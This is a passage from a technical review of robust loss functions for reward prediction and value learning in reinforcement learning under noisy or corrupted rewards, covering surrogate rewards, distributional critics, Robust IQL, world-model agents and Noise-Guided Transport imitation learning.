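| Hopper | 17 | 1,992 | 759 | 1,578 | 110% | 66% |
| HalfCheetah | −272 | 1,463 | −305 | 368 | 2,044% | 38% |
| Reacher | −43.1 | −6.4 | −37.8 | −35.7 | 40% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 2 | 2,672 | 321 | 431 | 35% | 5% |

HalfCheetah's baseline ended only 33 points from random, so an improvement of 673 points counts as a gain of 2,044%. The average gain on the other three tasks is 62%. The same happens at the highest level of Gaussian noise, where HalfCheetah gained 494% and the others an average of 70%. The formula can also give a useless agent a large gain. With 95% of Reacher's rewards blanked, the predictor's gain is 83%, although its return of −44.3 was slightly worse than that of random movements.

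The predictors still help, particularly on Hopper. With 40% of the rewards replaced, the mean squared error was 0.13 to 0.14 for the observed rewards and 0.005 to 0.027 for the predictions. At the lowest level of Gaussian noise, the predictions were less accurate than the noisy rewards on three of the four tasks, yet using them improved returns on all four. This is probably because a trained predictor makes much the same error each time the robot passes through a given state, which adds little variance to the updates.

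### Correcting for known error rates

Averaging removes variance but not bias. Wang and colleagues correct the bias by replacing each observed reward with a surrogate reward whose average equals the true reward. Suppose the true reward is +1 or −1, and a sensor misreads +1 as −1 in 20% of cases and −1 as +1 in 10%. An observed +1 is then replaced with 1.571 and an observed −1 with −1.286. When the true reward is +1, the average surrogate is 0.8 × 1.571 − 0.2 × 1.286 = 1. When it is −1, the average is 0.1 × 1.571 − 0.9 × 1.286 = −1.

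For more than two reward levels, the error rates form a confusion matrix C, whose entry in row j and column k is the probability that a true reward R_j appears as R_k. The surrogate rewards are C⁻¹R, where R is the vector of true levels. Continuous rewards must first be divided into intervals.

This correction stretches the observed rewards, whereas a robust loss limits the effect of extreme ones. Stretching them increases the variance, which in the example rises from 0.64 to 1.31 at a true reward of +1. If both error rates were 40%, an observed +1 would count as +5 and an observed −1 as −5, and the theoretical bound on the amount of data needed would be 25 times as large as with clean rewards.

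Wang and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and two small control tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns +1 per step for up to 200 steps. The noise turns some of these rewards into −1. If more than half flip, the average reward is negative and the agent does best by dropping the pole quickly. At a noise level of 0.7, an agent trained with the DQN algorithm scored 17. With surrogate rewards, it scored 186 when the researchers supplied the confusion matrix and 189 when the program estimated it.

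When most rewards have flipped, their mean and median are both negative, so no regression loss could correct the data. The experiments support this for the mean. Agents that only averaged the noisy rewards, following Romoff and colleagues, generally failed to find the best policy, but averaging the surrogate rewards often sped up learning.

The only continuous-control task was a pendulum, with its rewards divided into 17 intervals. At a noise level of 0.7, surrogate rewards raised the average score of one of the two algorithms tested from −7.35 to −2.26, where the best possible score is 0. This is limited evidence for robots. Estimating the matrix is also hard for them, because the program takes a majority vote over repeated observations of the same state and action, which a robot rarely provides. The vote also makes sense only if the true reward is the same each time.

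### Predicting an interval instead of a number

Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, apply the confusion matrix to rewards for simulated robots. They divide the reward range into equal intervals and move some rewards into other intervals, keeping each reward's position within its interval. If the range is 0 to 6 and each interval is 1 wide, a reward of 0.9 that moves up four intervals becomes 4.9.

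The reward model is a classifier that uses the state, action and next state to predict the probability that the observed reward falls in each interval. It treats the most probable interval as the true one. The program then shifts the observed reward by the difference between its interval and the predicted one. If the model predicts the interval from 0 to 1 and the observed reward is 4.9, the program subtracts four interval widths and recovers 0.9 exactly.

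Choosing the most probable interval matters more here than the loss does. Suppose 70% of the rewards move to one of the other five intervals, each equally likely. A true reward of 0.9 then averages 3.0 after corruption, while a true reward of 1.1 averages only 2.36, so a perfectly trained squared-loss model would rank the worse outcome higher. The medians, 2.9 and 2.1, are also in the wrong order. But the true interval still receives 30% of the observations and every other interval 14%, so the classifier can recover both rewards. However, if the true reward is itself random, choosing the most probable interval ignores rare large rewards.

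Chen and colleagues tested 6, 10 and 16 intervals with 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the rewards moved, on the same four robots as the 2018 study. Each setting had 50 runs of two million steps. The table gives each robot's average return over the 12 settings.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 2,188 | 1,282 | 1,589 | −41.9 |
| Squared-loss predictor (Romoff and colleagues) | 2,132 | 1,504 | 1,753 | −70.5 |
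| Surrogate rewards, true matrix supplied | 2,542 | 1,061 | 1,173 | −21.0 |
| Distributional critic, intervals supplied | 2,678 | 2,127 | 2,059 | −7.8 |
| Distributional critic, intervals inferred | 2,643 | 2,211 | 2,019 | −18.4 |

The critic that knows the intervals was best, or within 5% of the best, in 44 of the 48 settings, while the strongest competing method achieved this in 11. The version that infers the intervals also reached 44 when compared with the two other methods that need no advance knowledge. It trains several classifiers with different numbers of intervals. Their loss rises with the number of intervals until that number matches the number in the noise, then roughly levels off. A vote among the classifiers identifies where this happens.

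The noise in these 48 settings has exactly the form the critic assumes, so the figure of 44 is optimistic. With Gaussian noise and uniform replacement, the version that infers the intervals was best or tied in 10 of 12 comparisons, while the squared-loss predictor was best or tied in 7.

Surrogate rewards did worse than plain PPO on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, even with the true confusion matrix. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the method corrects each reward separately and learns nothing from similar states and actions. It also has a scaling factor that is hard to tune without clean rewards.

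### Why the squared-loss predictor did no better than PPO

The squared-loss predictor had a higher return than plain PPO in 24 of the 48 settings: all 12 on Walker2d, 10 on HalfCheetah, 2 on Hopper and none on Reacher. Chen and colleagues propose that the predictor reduces variance but first has to learn the reward's structure, which sometimes hurts more than the lower variance helps. Another reason is that PPO and the predictor both rely on the average observed reward, and this noise puts the averages in the wrong order.

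Neither reason explains why the gains reported in 2018 almost disappeared in the newer study under the same kind of noise. When uniform draws between −1 and 1 replaced 40% of the rewards, PPO's return on HalfCheetah fell from 1,392 to −432 in the 2018 study. In the newer study, the return was 2,621 without noise, 2,928 with it, and 2,825 when the predictor was used. The noise did no visible damage, so there was nothing for the predictor to correct.

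The scale of the rewards probably explains most of this. The 2018 error tables show roughly how large the true rewards were, because setting a share of the rewards to zero gives a mean squared error equal to that share times the mean squared reward. At a share of 95%, the error on HalfCheetah was 0.004, so a typical reward was about 0.065. The agents in those tests earned around 1 per step on the task's usual scale, so the training program appears to have shrunk the rewards ten to twenty times before the noise was added. Gaussian noise of 0.4 would then be about six times as large as the reward. In the 2025 study, PPO earned 2.6 per step on clean rewards, while the strongest Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 2.0.

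Another test by Chen and colleagues supports this explanation. When they drew the replacements from the whole range of possible rewards instead of from −1 to 1, PPO's return on HalfCheetah at 40% fell to 1,511, while the predictor's fell only to 2,219. A squared-loss predictor can apparently help when the noise is large compared with the reward. On Reacher, though, the predictor did worse than PPO after the same change, with a return of −55.8 compared with −44.5.

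### Giving distant labels more weight

The critic's loss does the opposite of what a robust loss does. It multiplies the cross-entropy for each observation by

1 + |ŷ − y| / (n − 1),

where y is the observed interval, ŷ is the interval that the model currently finds most probable and n is the number of intervals. An observation in the predicted interval has a weight of 1, and one at the opposite end of the range has a weight of 2. Chen and colleagues call this ordinal cross-entropy.

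Replacing plain cross-entropy with the loss that favours surprising observations, and changing nothing else, raised the return on every robot. Averaged over the 12 settings, the return rose from 852 to 2,127 on HalfCheetah, from 2,199 to 2,678 on Hopper, from 1,748 to 2,059 on Walker2d and from −12.2 to −7.8 on Reacher. This is the clearest ablation of a reward loss under deliberately added noise.

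Their explanation is that good rewards are rare early in training. A HalfCheetah episode always runs to its time limit, so a poor policy fills the data with low rewards, and a model trained with plain cross-entropy tends to predict the most common interval everywhere. In one setting they examined closely, both models predicted the most common interval well, but only the one trained with the ordinal loss soon learned the rarer ones. A Huber loss could have the same problem as plain cross-entropy, since it also limits the influence of surprising but correct rewards.

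The weighting is mild, however. The weight never exceeds 2, so the gradient in the logits is still at most 2√2, or about 2.8, as long as the program treats the weight as a constant. The noise was also relatively easy to tolerate, because it scattered the corrupted rewards over all the other intervals. If an adversary sent them all to the far end of the range, the doubled weight would stop the model from settling on the true interval once a third of the rewards were corrupt, compared with half for plain cross-entropy.

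The bins protect against gross outliers. The version that infers the intervals sets its range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the rewards in the latest 20 rounds of training. Using only recent rewards matters because the range has to rise as the policy improves. On HalfCheetah with clean rewards, the return was 2,698 with this window and 1,668 with all rewards since the start of training.

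A range from the 1st to the 99th percentile excludes outliers only if they make up less than 1% of the data on either side. Suppose clean rewards lie between 0 and 10 and 2% of the observations are −1,000. The 1st percentile is then −1,000, and dividing the range from −1,000 to 10 into six intervals makes each about 168 wide, so all the clean rewards fall in the top one. The correction would raise an outlier by five intervals, to about −158, which is still far below every clean reward. The range also cuts off the top 1% of correct rewards, which may be the first successes.

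### Where a Huber loss would have made a difference

For the 2018 noise, a Huber loss with a threshold of 1 would have made almost no difference. The uniform draws lie between −1 and 1 and the scaled rewards were close to zero, so nearly every residual would have stayed inside the threshold. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 exceeds 1 in magnitude in only about 1.2% of cases, and the squared loss is more efficient for Gaussian noise. With most rewards set to zero, the absolute loss would have been far worse than the squared loss, because the median reward is zero in every state and the model would have learned to predict zero everywhere.

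Robust regression is more promising for the interval noise. When 30% of the rewards are corrupted, the other 70% are still correct, so the median equals the true reward. In the example with six intervals, true rewards of 0.9 and 1.1 have averages of 1.8 and 1.64, again in the wrong order. A Huber loss with a threshold of 0.1 gives 0.94 and 1.13, which are in the right order. A robust regression could therefore have rivalled the critic at noise rates of 10% and 30%, though probably not at 70%. Without that baseline, we cannot tell how much of the critic's advantage at the lower rates requires classification.

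None of the three studies added rare gross errors. The uniform and interval noise is bounded, and the Gaussian noise has light tails.

### Reward losses in world-model agents

Some of the strongest agents for continuous control have a reward model as part of a world model, which predicts the states and rewards that result from actions. The agents use the world model to plan or to train on simulated experience, so errors in the predicted rewards directly affect their decisions.

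Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, present one such agent, DreamerV3, which uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks. They explicitly reject the Huber loss, arguing that it and the absolute loss "stagnate learning", while the squared loss can diverge when targets are large. Learning slowly from large targets protects a model from an outlier of 1,000, but it also delays learning when a reward of 1,000 is correct.

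Their alternative is a two-hot loss with bins spaced exponentially from about −485 million to 485 million. The size of a target does not affect the size of the gradient, and no realistic reward falls outside the range. But like other two-hot losses with a wide enough range, it learns the mean, which is 101 for the earlier ten rewards with one corrupted to 1,001. The design makes training stable across reward scales, but because it keeps rare large rewards at full value, it offers little protection from corrupted ones.

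*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes an agent that plans a few steps ahead by adding up predicted rewards and a final value. It was tested on 104 continuous-control tasks with one set of hyperparameters. Because reward sizes vary widely between tasks, the agent also predicts rewards by cross-entropy over bins, but in a log-transformed space. The log transform can greatly reduce the effect of outliers. If a model replaces each of the ten rewards r with ln(1 + r), averages the results and transforms the average back, it predicts 2.7 instead of 101. The same compression would bias the model against rare large rewards, much as a small Huber threshold does.

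Both papers report ablations in which the regression method contributes to performance, but neither includes an experiment with deliberately corrupted rewards. The August 2026 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control and lists robustness among the open problems.

The best comparison of the squared loss with a bounded-gradient loss for reward prediction comes from *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its agent, MR.Q, predicts rewards with a two-hot loss and trains its value function with the Huber loss, a pairing that *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes. Replacing the two-hot reward loss with the squared loss had these effects:

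| Tasks | Change in score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium locomotion (relative to the TD3 algorithm) | +0.10 | −0.02 to 0.19 |
| Control Suite, joint readings (thousands of points) | −0.06 | −0.08 to −0.05 |
| Control Suite, camera images (thousands of points) | −0.05 | −0.07 to −0.04 |
| Atari games (relative to human players) | −0.79 | −0.86 to −0.73 |

With clean rewards, the choice of loss made little difference for simulated robots, though the squared loss may have been slightly better on the Gymnasium tasks. The choice had a large effect in Atari. MR.Q uses reward prediction only to train its internal representation of states and actions, and its value function still learns from the observed rewards. The ablation therefore measures how useful the learned features are, not how accurate the predicted rewards are.

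No published work appears to directly compare the Huber and squared losses for reward prediction in continuous control, with or without added noise. The closest work is on value functions. For example, *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) applies the Huber loss to errors in the estimated return.

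## Experiments with the Huber loss in value learning under corrupted rewards

A Q-function learns by regression, like a reward model, but its target is r + γV(s′) and its residual is the temporal-difference (TD) error. If γ = 0, the target is the reward alone and the Q-function is a reward model. A corrupted reward changes the residual by the same amount for a Q-function as for a reward model, so tests on value functions are the closest substitute for the missing tests on predictors of immediate reward.

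The analogy fails where the target contains the network's own estimate. A reward model's error at one state affects only that state and similar ones, but a Q-function's error also spreads to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, 37% of the error remains a hundred steps earlier. The Huber loss can limit the original error but does little to stop it from spreading, because every target that includes the wrong value is off by the same amount, so none is an outlier. A TD error can also be large when every reward is correct, because the network's estimate of the next state's value is wrong.

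### Error clipping in DQN

The Huber loss entered deep reinforcement learning through DQN, the Q-learning program that Mnih and colleagues trained to play Atari games from screen images. DQN clips each TD error to between −1 and 1 before updating the network. The clipped error is the gradient of a Huber loss with a threshold of 1, and many later implementers describe it that way.

DQN computes its targets with a frozen copy of the network, which it refreshes periodically. Each update is a semi-gradient, because it differentiates the prediction but treats the target as a constant, even though the target depends on the same network. Patterson, Liao and White argue in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* that clipping inside a semi-gradient update minimises no known loss, and that nobody has worked out where DQN's updates converge. Between refreshes the targets stay fixed and DQN performs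 ordinary Huber regression, so the objection applies to training as a whole, where each refresh changes the loss.

### A Huber loss on the average error

Patterson and colleagues propose a loss that does have a definite minimum. The Bellman error of a state is its average TD error, E[e | s]. Their mean Huber Bellman error applies the Huber loss ρ to this average and sums over states, weighting each by how often the agent visits it:

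Σ d(s) · ρ(E[e | s]).

DQN clips individual errors before averaging them, whereas the Huber Bellman error averages first, and this order matters a great deal when rewards are corrupt. Suppose an episode always ends after the state with the ten rewards, nine near 1 and one of 11, so that the target is the reward alone. Clipping individual errors at 0.5 gives the usual Huber estimate of 1.056, while the Huber Bellman error is smallest at the mean, 2.0, where the average error is zero. If every state has its own estimate, minimizing the squared, absolute or Huber Bellman error gives the true expected return. The Huber version matters only when states share parameters, because it then stops a few states with large average errors from dominating the fit. The Huber Bellman error avoids the bias against rare large rewards but doesn't protect against corrupted ones.

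The loss is awkward to minimise because its gradient is the product of two averages, the clipped E[e | s] and the average derivative of e. An unbiased estimate needs two independent next states from the same starting state, which a robot can rarely collect. Patterson and colleagues avoid this problem as follows.

1. They write the Huber loss as a maximum, ρ(x) = max (hx − ½h²), with h restricted to [−δ, δ]. The best h is x clipped to that range. For x = 3 and δ = 1, it is 1 and the maximum is 2.5, which agrees with the usual formula.
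2. They put E[e | s] in place of x and give each state its own h(s). Training now has to minimise Σ d(s)(h(s)E[e | s] − ½h(s)²) over the value function and maximise it over h, which makes it a saddle-point problem. The average error appears only once in each term, so a single transition gives an unbiased gradient.
3. A second function learns to predict the TD error by squared loss, and the program clips its output to [−δ, δ] to obtain h.
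4. The value function's parameters move in the direction h(s)(∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′)).

For control, a variant worked much better. It moves the parameters along e∇V(s) − γh(s)∇V(s′), where e is the raw TD error, so a single reward of −1,000 can still cause an enormous update despite the Huber loss. The control algorithm QRC-Huber is based on this variant, adapted to Q-functions.

On small prediction problems, the Huber solution was far better than the squared one when very different states shared features. In one two-state problem, the squared solution had about twenty times the error of the Huber solution. On ordinary random walks, the squared loss was slightly better. The Huber solution was slightly better on a problem with a real outlier, a starting state with a 1% chance of ending the episode at a reward of −1,000. When V is linear and h comes from the same class of functions, the two losses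 have the same solution, so the Huber loss affects only how training reaches it. In the online tests, the Huber loss often allowed a wider range of step sizes.

The control tests covered five tasks with discrete actions, with 100 runs of each algorithm per task. QRC-Huber was among the best on all five. QRC, the same algorithm without clipping, did badly on Cliff World, where stepping off a cliff brings a large penalty. Underestimating that penalty does no harm, because the agent only has to learn that the cliff is worse than the path. On MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, the average scaled scores were 0.53 for QRC-Huber, 0.47 for QRC and 0.36 for DQN. Comparing QRC-Huber with QRC isolates the effect of the Huber loss, a gain of 0.06. No MinAtar reward exceeds 1 and none of the tests had corrupted rewards, so this gain is evidence about stable training more than about outliers.

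### Clean rewards and the choice of optimiser

The Huber loss may be a poor default for DQN. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021) trained DQN with the Adam optimiser and compared the Huber and squared losses on four classic control tasks (CartPole, Acrobot, LunarLander and MountainCar) and the five MinAtar games (Asterix, Breakout, Freeway, Seaquest and SpaceInvaders). The squared loss did much better on all nine. DQN with the squared loss sometimes even beat Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN.

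They then ran both losses with two optimisers, Adam and RMSProp, on 60 full Atari games, five times each. Adam with the squared loss performed best overall. With RMSProp, which the original DQN used, the Huber loss tended to do better. Choosing the Huber loss for DQN was therefore reasonable at the time, but the same choice isn't justified with Adam.

These experiments added no artificial noise, and Atari agents usually train on clipped rewards, which removes most outliers. They therefore measure how much a robust loss hurts performance on clean data, which can evidently be a lot. In LunarLander, a crash gives -100 points and a landing gives at least 100, so a threshold of 1 would clip the most informative rewards.

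### Setting the threshold from the noise

Some agents learn quantiles of the return instead of its mean, usually with the quantile Huber loss. For the quantile at level q, this loss multiplies the Huber loss by q when the target is above the prediction and by 1 − q when the target is below. The threshold is normally 1, whatever the size of the rewards.

*A Robust Quantile Huber Loss with Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (Malekzadeh, Plataniotis and colleagues, 2024) derives the Huber threshold from the data. The derivation assumes Gaussian noise in both the target and the predicted quantile, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the loss is based on the distance between the two distributions. For a gap u between target and prediction, this distance is the average of |u + bZ|, where Z is standard Gaussian and b = |σ₁ − σ₂|. Subtracting a constant makes the loss zero at u = 0. The loss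 is roughly quadratic for gaps well below b and linear for gaps well above it, so b serves as the Huber threshold.

Malekzadeh and colleagues describe their loss as more robust to outliers than the Huber loss. But its gradient is 2Φ(u/b) − 1, where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function, and this approaches 1 as the gap u grows. The gradient of a Huber loss divided by its threshold has the same limit, so a gross outlier produces an equally large gradient under both. The estimate of b is also fragile because it relies on ordinary standard deviations, which outliers inflate, and it falls to zero when target and prediction are equally noisy, however large the noise.

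On 55 Atari games, the estimated threshold raised QR-DQN's median score from 193% to 204% of human level, and the full new loss raised it to 209%. For FQF, a stronger algorithm, the median rose from 272% to 275% with the estimated threshold and to 281% with the full loss. These gains are small, and the games again had no added noise. A simulation of hedging financial options better supports the method, because the estimated threshold b settled near 2, which was also the best of the fixed thresholds.

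### Robust IQL

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested the Huber loss on simulated robots with deliberately corrupted rewards. They used offline reinforcement learning, where the program learns from a fixed data set without trying out actions during training.

The experiments started from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains three networks. The Q-function learns to predict the target r + γV(s′) with a squared loss. The value function V learns from Q with an asymmetric squared loss, weighted 0.7 when Q is above V and 0.3 when it is below, which pulls V towards the values of the better actions in the data. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(3(Q − V)).

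The imitation step already makes IQL fairly robust. When Yang and colleagues kept the same value learning but replaced the imitation step with policy updates that follow the gradient of the Q-function, the score under mixed corruption dropped almost to zero.

Robust IQL modifies IQL by normalising the states, training the Q-function with the Huber loss, and replacing the minimum of two Q-functions with a quantile of three or five. It still trains V with squared loss. Its Huber loss is the standard one divided by δ, so the gradient with respect to the error e is e/δ up to the threshold δ and ±1 beyond it. Lowering δ therefore doesn't shrink the gradients of large errors.

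The main data sets contain experience an agent gathered while learning to control HalfCheetah, Walker2d or Hopper. Yang and colleagues corrupted 30% of the transitions, altering one element (states, actions, rewards or next states) at a time. For every element except rewards, the random attack adds uniform noise of up to one standard deviation, and the adversarial attack searches the same range for values that minimize a previously trained Q-function. For rewards, the random attack replaces them with values drawn uniformly from −30 to 30, and the adversarial attack reverses their sign. The range is wide because offline algorithms performed well under smaller reward noise.

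The table gives average scores over the three robots in a clean simulator, where 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

| Corrupted element | IQL, random | Robust IQL, random | IQL, adversarial | Robust IQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Observations | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Actions | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Dynamics | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |

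Robust IQL gains most when the dynamics are corrupted. It gains only 7 to 11 points when the rewards are corrupted. Plain IQL loses less performance in that case, probably because the reward attacks leave the ranking of behaviours intact. The random attack shrinks every expected reward to 0.7 times its true value, and the sign reversal shrinks it to 0.4 times.

Results under a harsher attack support this explanation. Multiplying 30% of the rewards by −2 reduces the average to a tenth of the true reward but leaves the median correct. On Walker2d, IQL's score dropped from 73.5 under the milder attack to 22.9, while Robust IQL's dropped only from 85.0 to 81.1. On Hopper, however, both scores fell sharply, IQL's from 57.3 to 24.7 and Robust IQL's from 65.8 to 35.5.

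The gap was also wide on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. With a fifth of the rewards corrupted, IQL averaged 5.6 over four mazes and Robust IQL averaged 33.0. The goal reward is rare in the data set as a whole, but it is what the agent normally receives at the goal. The Huber loss should therefore not discard it as an outlier if the value or reward model can tell the goal from other places.

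### Heavy tails and the contribution of the Huber loss

The argument for using the Huber loss in Robust IQL is that the targets can be heavy-tailed. After three million training steps, Yang and colleagues collected 2,048 targets and computed their kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. Corrupting the dynamics raised the kurtosis sharply, while corrupting the rewards hardly changed it. Higher kurtosis generally went with lower scores. Corrupting the dynamics probably has this effect because a corrupted next state can be unlike anything in the data, so V may be wildly wrong there.

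This doesn't show that a reward model could do without a robust loss, because the Huber loss acts on residuals and the measurement used targets. It pooled targets from all states, and a robot that steadily earns 3 per step has a value near 300, so a reward that is off by 30 has little effect on the distribution of targets. If a reward model predicted the true rewards almost exactly, the random attack would give its residuals a kurtosis of about 6.

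Yang and colleagues also removed each of the three changes in turn on Walker2d and Hopper. With all four elements corrupted, removing the Huber loss hurt most. With one element corrupted at a time, the Huber loss was more useful for rewards and dynamics, while the quantile estimate was more useful for observations and actions. Normalising the states helped in every case. The paper reports these results only in charts, so the 11-point gain on random reward corruption can't be divided exactly among the three changes. The ablations are still the most direct evidence that a Huber loss helps a simulated robot learn from corrupted rewards.

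Yang and colleagues selected the threshold δ from 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3 separately for each robot and type of corruption, along with the settings of the quantile estimate, but kept IQL's settings the same throughout, which weakens the evidence somewhat. For reward corruption, the selected values ranged from 0.1 to 3. An engineer with a real data set wouldn't know which type of corruption to tune for. Yang and colleagues' advice on δ is also confusing, because it describes small values as close to the squared loss, and their own formula implies the reverse. By the formula, δ = 0.1 gives a nearly absolute loss, so their finding that this value performed most like plain IQL under mixed corruption would mean that such a loss brought little benefit.

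Their theorem for the Huber loss is of limited help here. It applies the adaptive Huber regression of Sun and colleagues to the targets, so it assumes that the errors average zero and that the threshold is suitably chosen. Reversing the sign of rewards violates the zero-average assumption.

### Where Robust IQL stands now

Later methods outperform Robust IQL when several elements are corrupted, but apparently not when only the rewards are. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) introduces TRACER, which keeps the Huber loss, learns a distribution of values and gives less weight to data where that distribution is spread out. With only the rewards corrupted, TRACER scored 70.4 and Robust IQL 70.5 under the random attack, and both scored 65.0 under the adversarial one. With all four elements corrupted, TRACER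 averaged 24.5, Robust IQL 20.3 and plain IQL 18.3.

*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repairs the data before training. It uses two diffusion models, which are generative models that learn to remove noise. The first identifies corrupted entries, and the second, trained on the remaining data, replaces them with plausible values. The tests corrupted either the states or the states, actions and rewards together, but never the rewards alone. They covered twelve data sets, including robot-hand and kitchen tasks and some very small samples. The table shows average scores with states, actions and rewards all corrupted. The Robust Decision Transformer in the last row predicts actions from sequences of past experience and corrects suspicious actions and rewards as it trains.

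| Method | Random | Random, repaired | Adversarial | Adversarial, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 19.0 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 42.0 |
| Robust IQL | 22.9 | 37.0 | 27.5 | 39.4 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 51.8 | 55.7 | 41.7 | 49.3 |

Under adversarial corruption, Robust IQL performed worse than IQL, the method it was meant to improve. Repairing the data helped both methods more than switching from one to the other did.

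Other recent work builds on Robust IQL. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) uses it for the offline stage, before the agent continues learning by interaction. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that Robust IQL still loses much of its performance when observations or several elements of the data are corrupted. It keeps the Huber loss but changes the optimiser to favour parameters where the loss stays low when they change slightly. This improved both IQL and Robust IQL.

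## Experiments with rewards learned from demonstrations

Robust IQL learns from recorded rewards. Demonstrations contain only states and actions, so a reward model has no observed reward to compute a residual from and has to learn what distinguishes the expert's behaviour. Noise-Guided Transport, by Blondé and colleagues, still uses the Huber loss by default, with a threshold of 1, but applies it to the difference between the outputs of two neural networks. The method matches the expert on most of the simulated robots tested. No experiment replaces the Huber loss with the squared loss, so its contribution is less clear.

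### Matching a random network

Most methods of this kind build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's state–action pairs from the agent's. The agent earns a high reward when the classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's. Training alternates between the agent and the classifier. With few demonstrations, the classifier can soon separate the two sets perfectly, and its scores then give the agent little guidance.

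Noise-Guided Transport sets the reward model a harder task.

1. For each input x, usually a state and an action, the frozen random network f† outputs 32 numbers. The trainable network f has the same architecture.
2. The agent acts, and the program stores the transitions in a replay buffer, without rewards.
3. The program draws 256 transitions from the demonstrations and 256 from the buffer, and updates f to lower the mismatch on the first set and raise it on the second.
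4. The agent trains on transitions from the buffer with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. The reward is exp(−h(x)), where h(x) is the mismatch between the two networks as measured by the chosen loss.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to ten million time steps. In step 3, f minimises

L = (average h over expert transitions) − (average h over agent transitions).

The random outputs contain no information about the task, but f reproduces them only where it was trained to, so a small mismatch indicates behaviour like the expert's. Under the Huber loss, a perfect match gives a reward of 1, and the reward falls towards 0 as the mismatch grows.

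An earlier method, random expert distillation, uses only the first half of L and finishes training the reward model before the agent starts. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) tested it on simulated robots and found that its returns plateaued on every task. Once an agent behaved roughly like the expert, it received almost the same reward whatever it did, so it merely stayed upright until the episode ended. The second half of L avoids this by training the reward model on whatever differences remain between the agent and the expert.

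### Raising a mismatch

In ordinary regression, the gradient of the squared loss shrinks as the prediction nears its target. The second half of L instead trains f to move its outputs away from their targets on the agent's transitions, so under the squared loss every update makes the next gradient larger.

Suppose one output has a mismatch of 1 on an agent transition and depends on its own parameter. Plain gradient ascent updates that parameter with a step size of 0.1. Under the squared loss, each update increases the mismatch by a tenth of its current value, so it reaches about 13,800 after 100 updates. Under the Huber loss with δ = 1, each update adds 0.1, so the mismatch reaches 11 after the same number of updates.

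Blondé and colleagues train with Adam, whose steps depend little on the overall size of the gradient, so the mismatch would grow at a fairly steady rate under either loss. But Adam does not change each transition's share of the batch gradient. Suppose a batch has 256 agent transitions. A robot is falling over in 10 of them, which already have a mismatch of 20 each, while the other 246 look more like the expert's and have a mismatch of 0.5 each. If the network's output is equally sensitive to its weights on every transition, the falls supply 62% of the gradient under the squared loss, although the reward model already tells them apart from the expert's transitions easily. Under the Huber loss they supply 7.5%, and the rest comes from the harder cases.

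The choice of loss also affects how much reward poor behaviour still receives. The table shows the gradient and the reward for a single output.

| Mismatch | Push, squared | Push, Huber | Reward, squared | Reward, Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.000004 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | about 10⁻²² | 0.00007 |

Under the squared loss, a bad attempt and a much worse one both receive almost no reward, which makes it hard for the agent to improve from a poor start.

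A bias in f can cause another kind of runaway training. Suppose the two networks differ by b on expert data and by b + 1 on agent data, where b is a bias that training can change freely. Under the squared loss, L equals ½b² − ½(b + 1)² = −b − ½, which falls without limit as b grows. Training would keep raising b, increasing the mismatch on both expert and agent data and driving every reward toward zero. Under the Huber loss, L falls from −0.5 at b = 0 to −1 at b = 1 and then stays there, because the gradients of the expert and agent terms cancel. At b = 1, the expert's reward is 0.61 and the agent's is 0.22.

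Blondé and colleagues attribute part of the method's stability to the frozen network, whose outputs anchor those of f. In this example, they do so only under the Huber loss. However, the default settings list an "output post-tanh rescale" of 5.0. If this means that each output is passed through tanh and then multiplied by 5, no mismatch can exceed 10, and even the squared loss would stay bounded.

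### The transport distance

The earth mover's distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved that it equals the largest gap between the averages of h under the two distributions, among all functions h with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Minimising L over such functions therefore gives minus the earth mover's distance between the agent's behaviour and the expert's. The reward model trains to find the largest gap, which the agent trains to remove.

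For example, suppose an expert always runs at a speed of 1, while the agent spends half its time at 1 and half at 3. Half of the agent's probability has to move by 2, so the distance is 1. The function h(x) = |x − 1| averages 0 for the expert and 1 for the agent, so it achieves this distance. It also produces a sensible reward, which is highest at the expert's speed.

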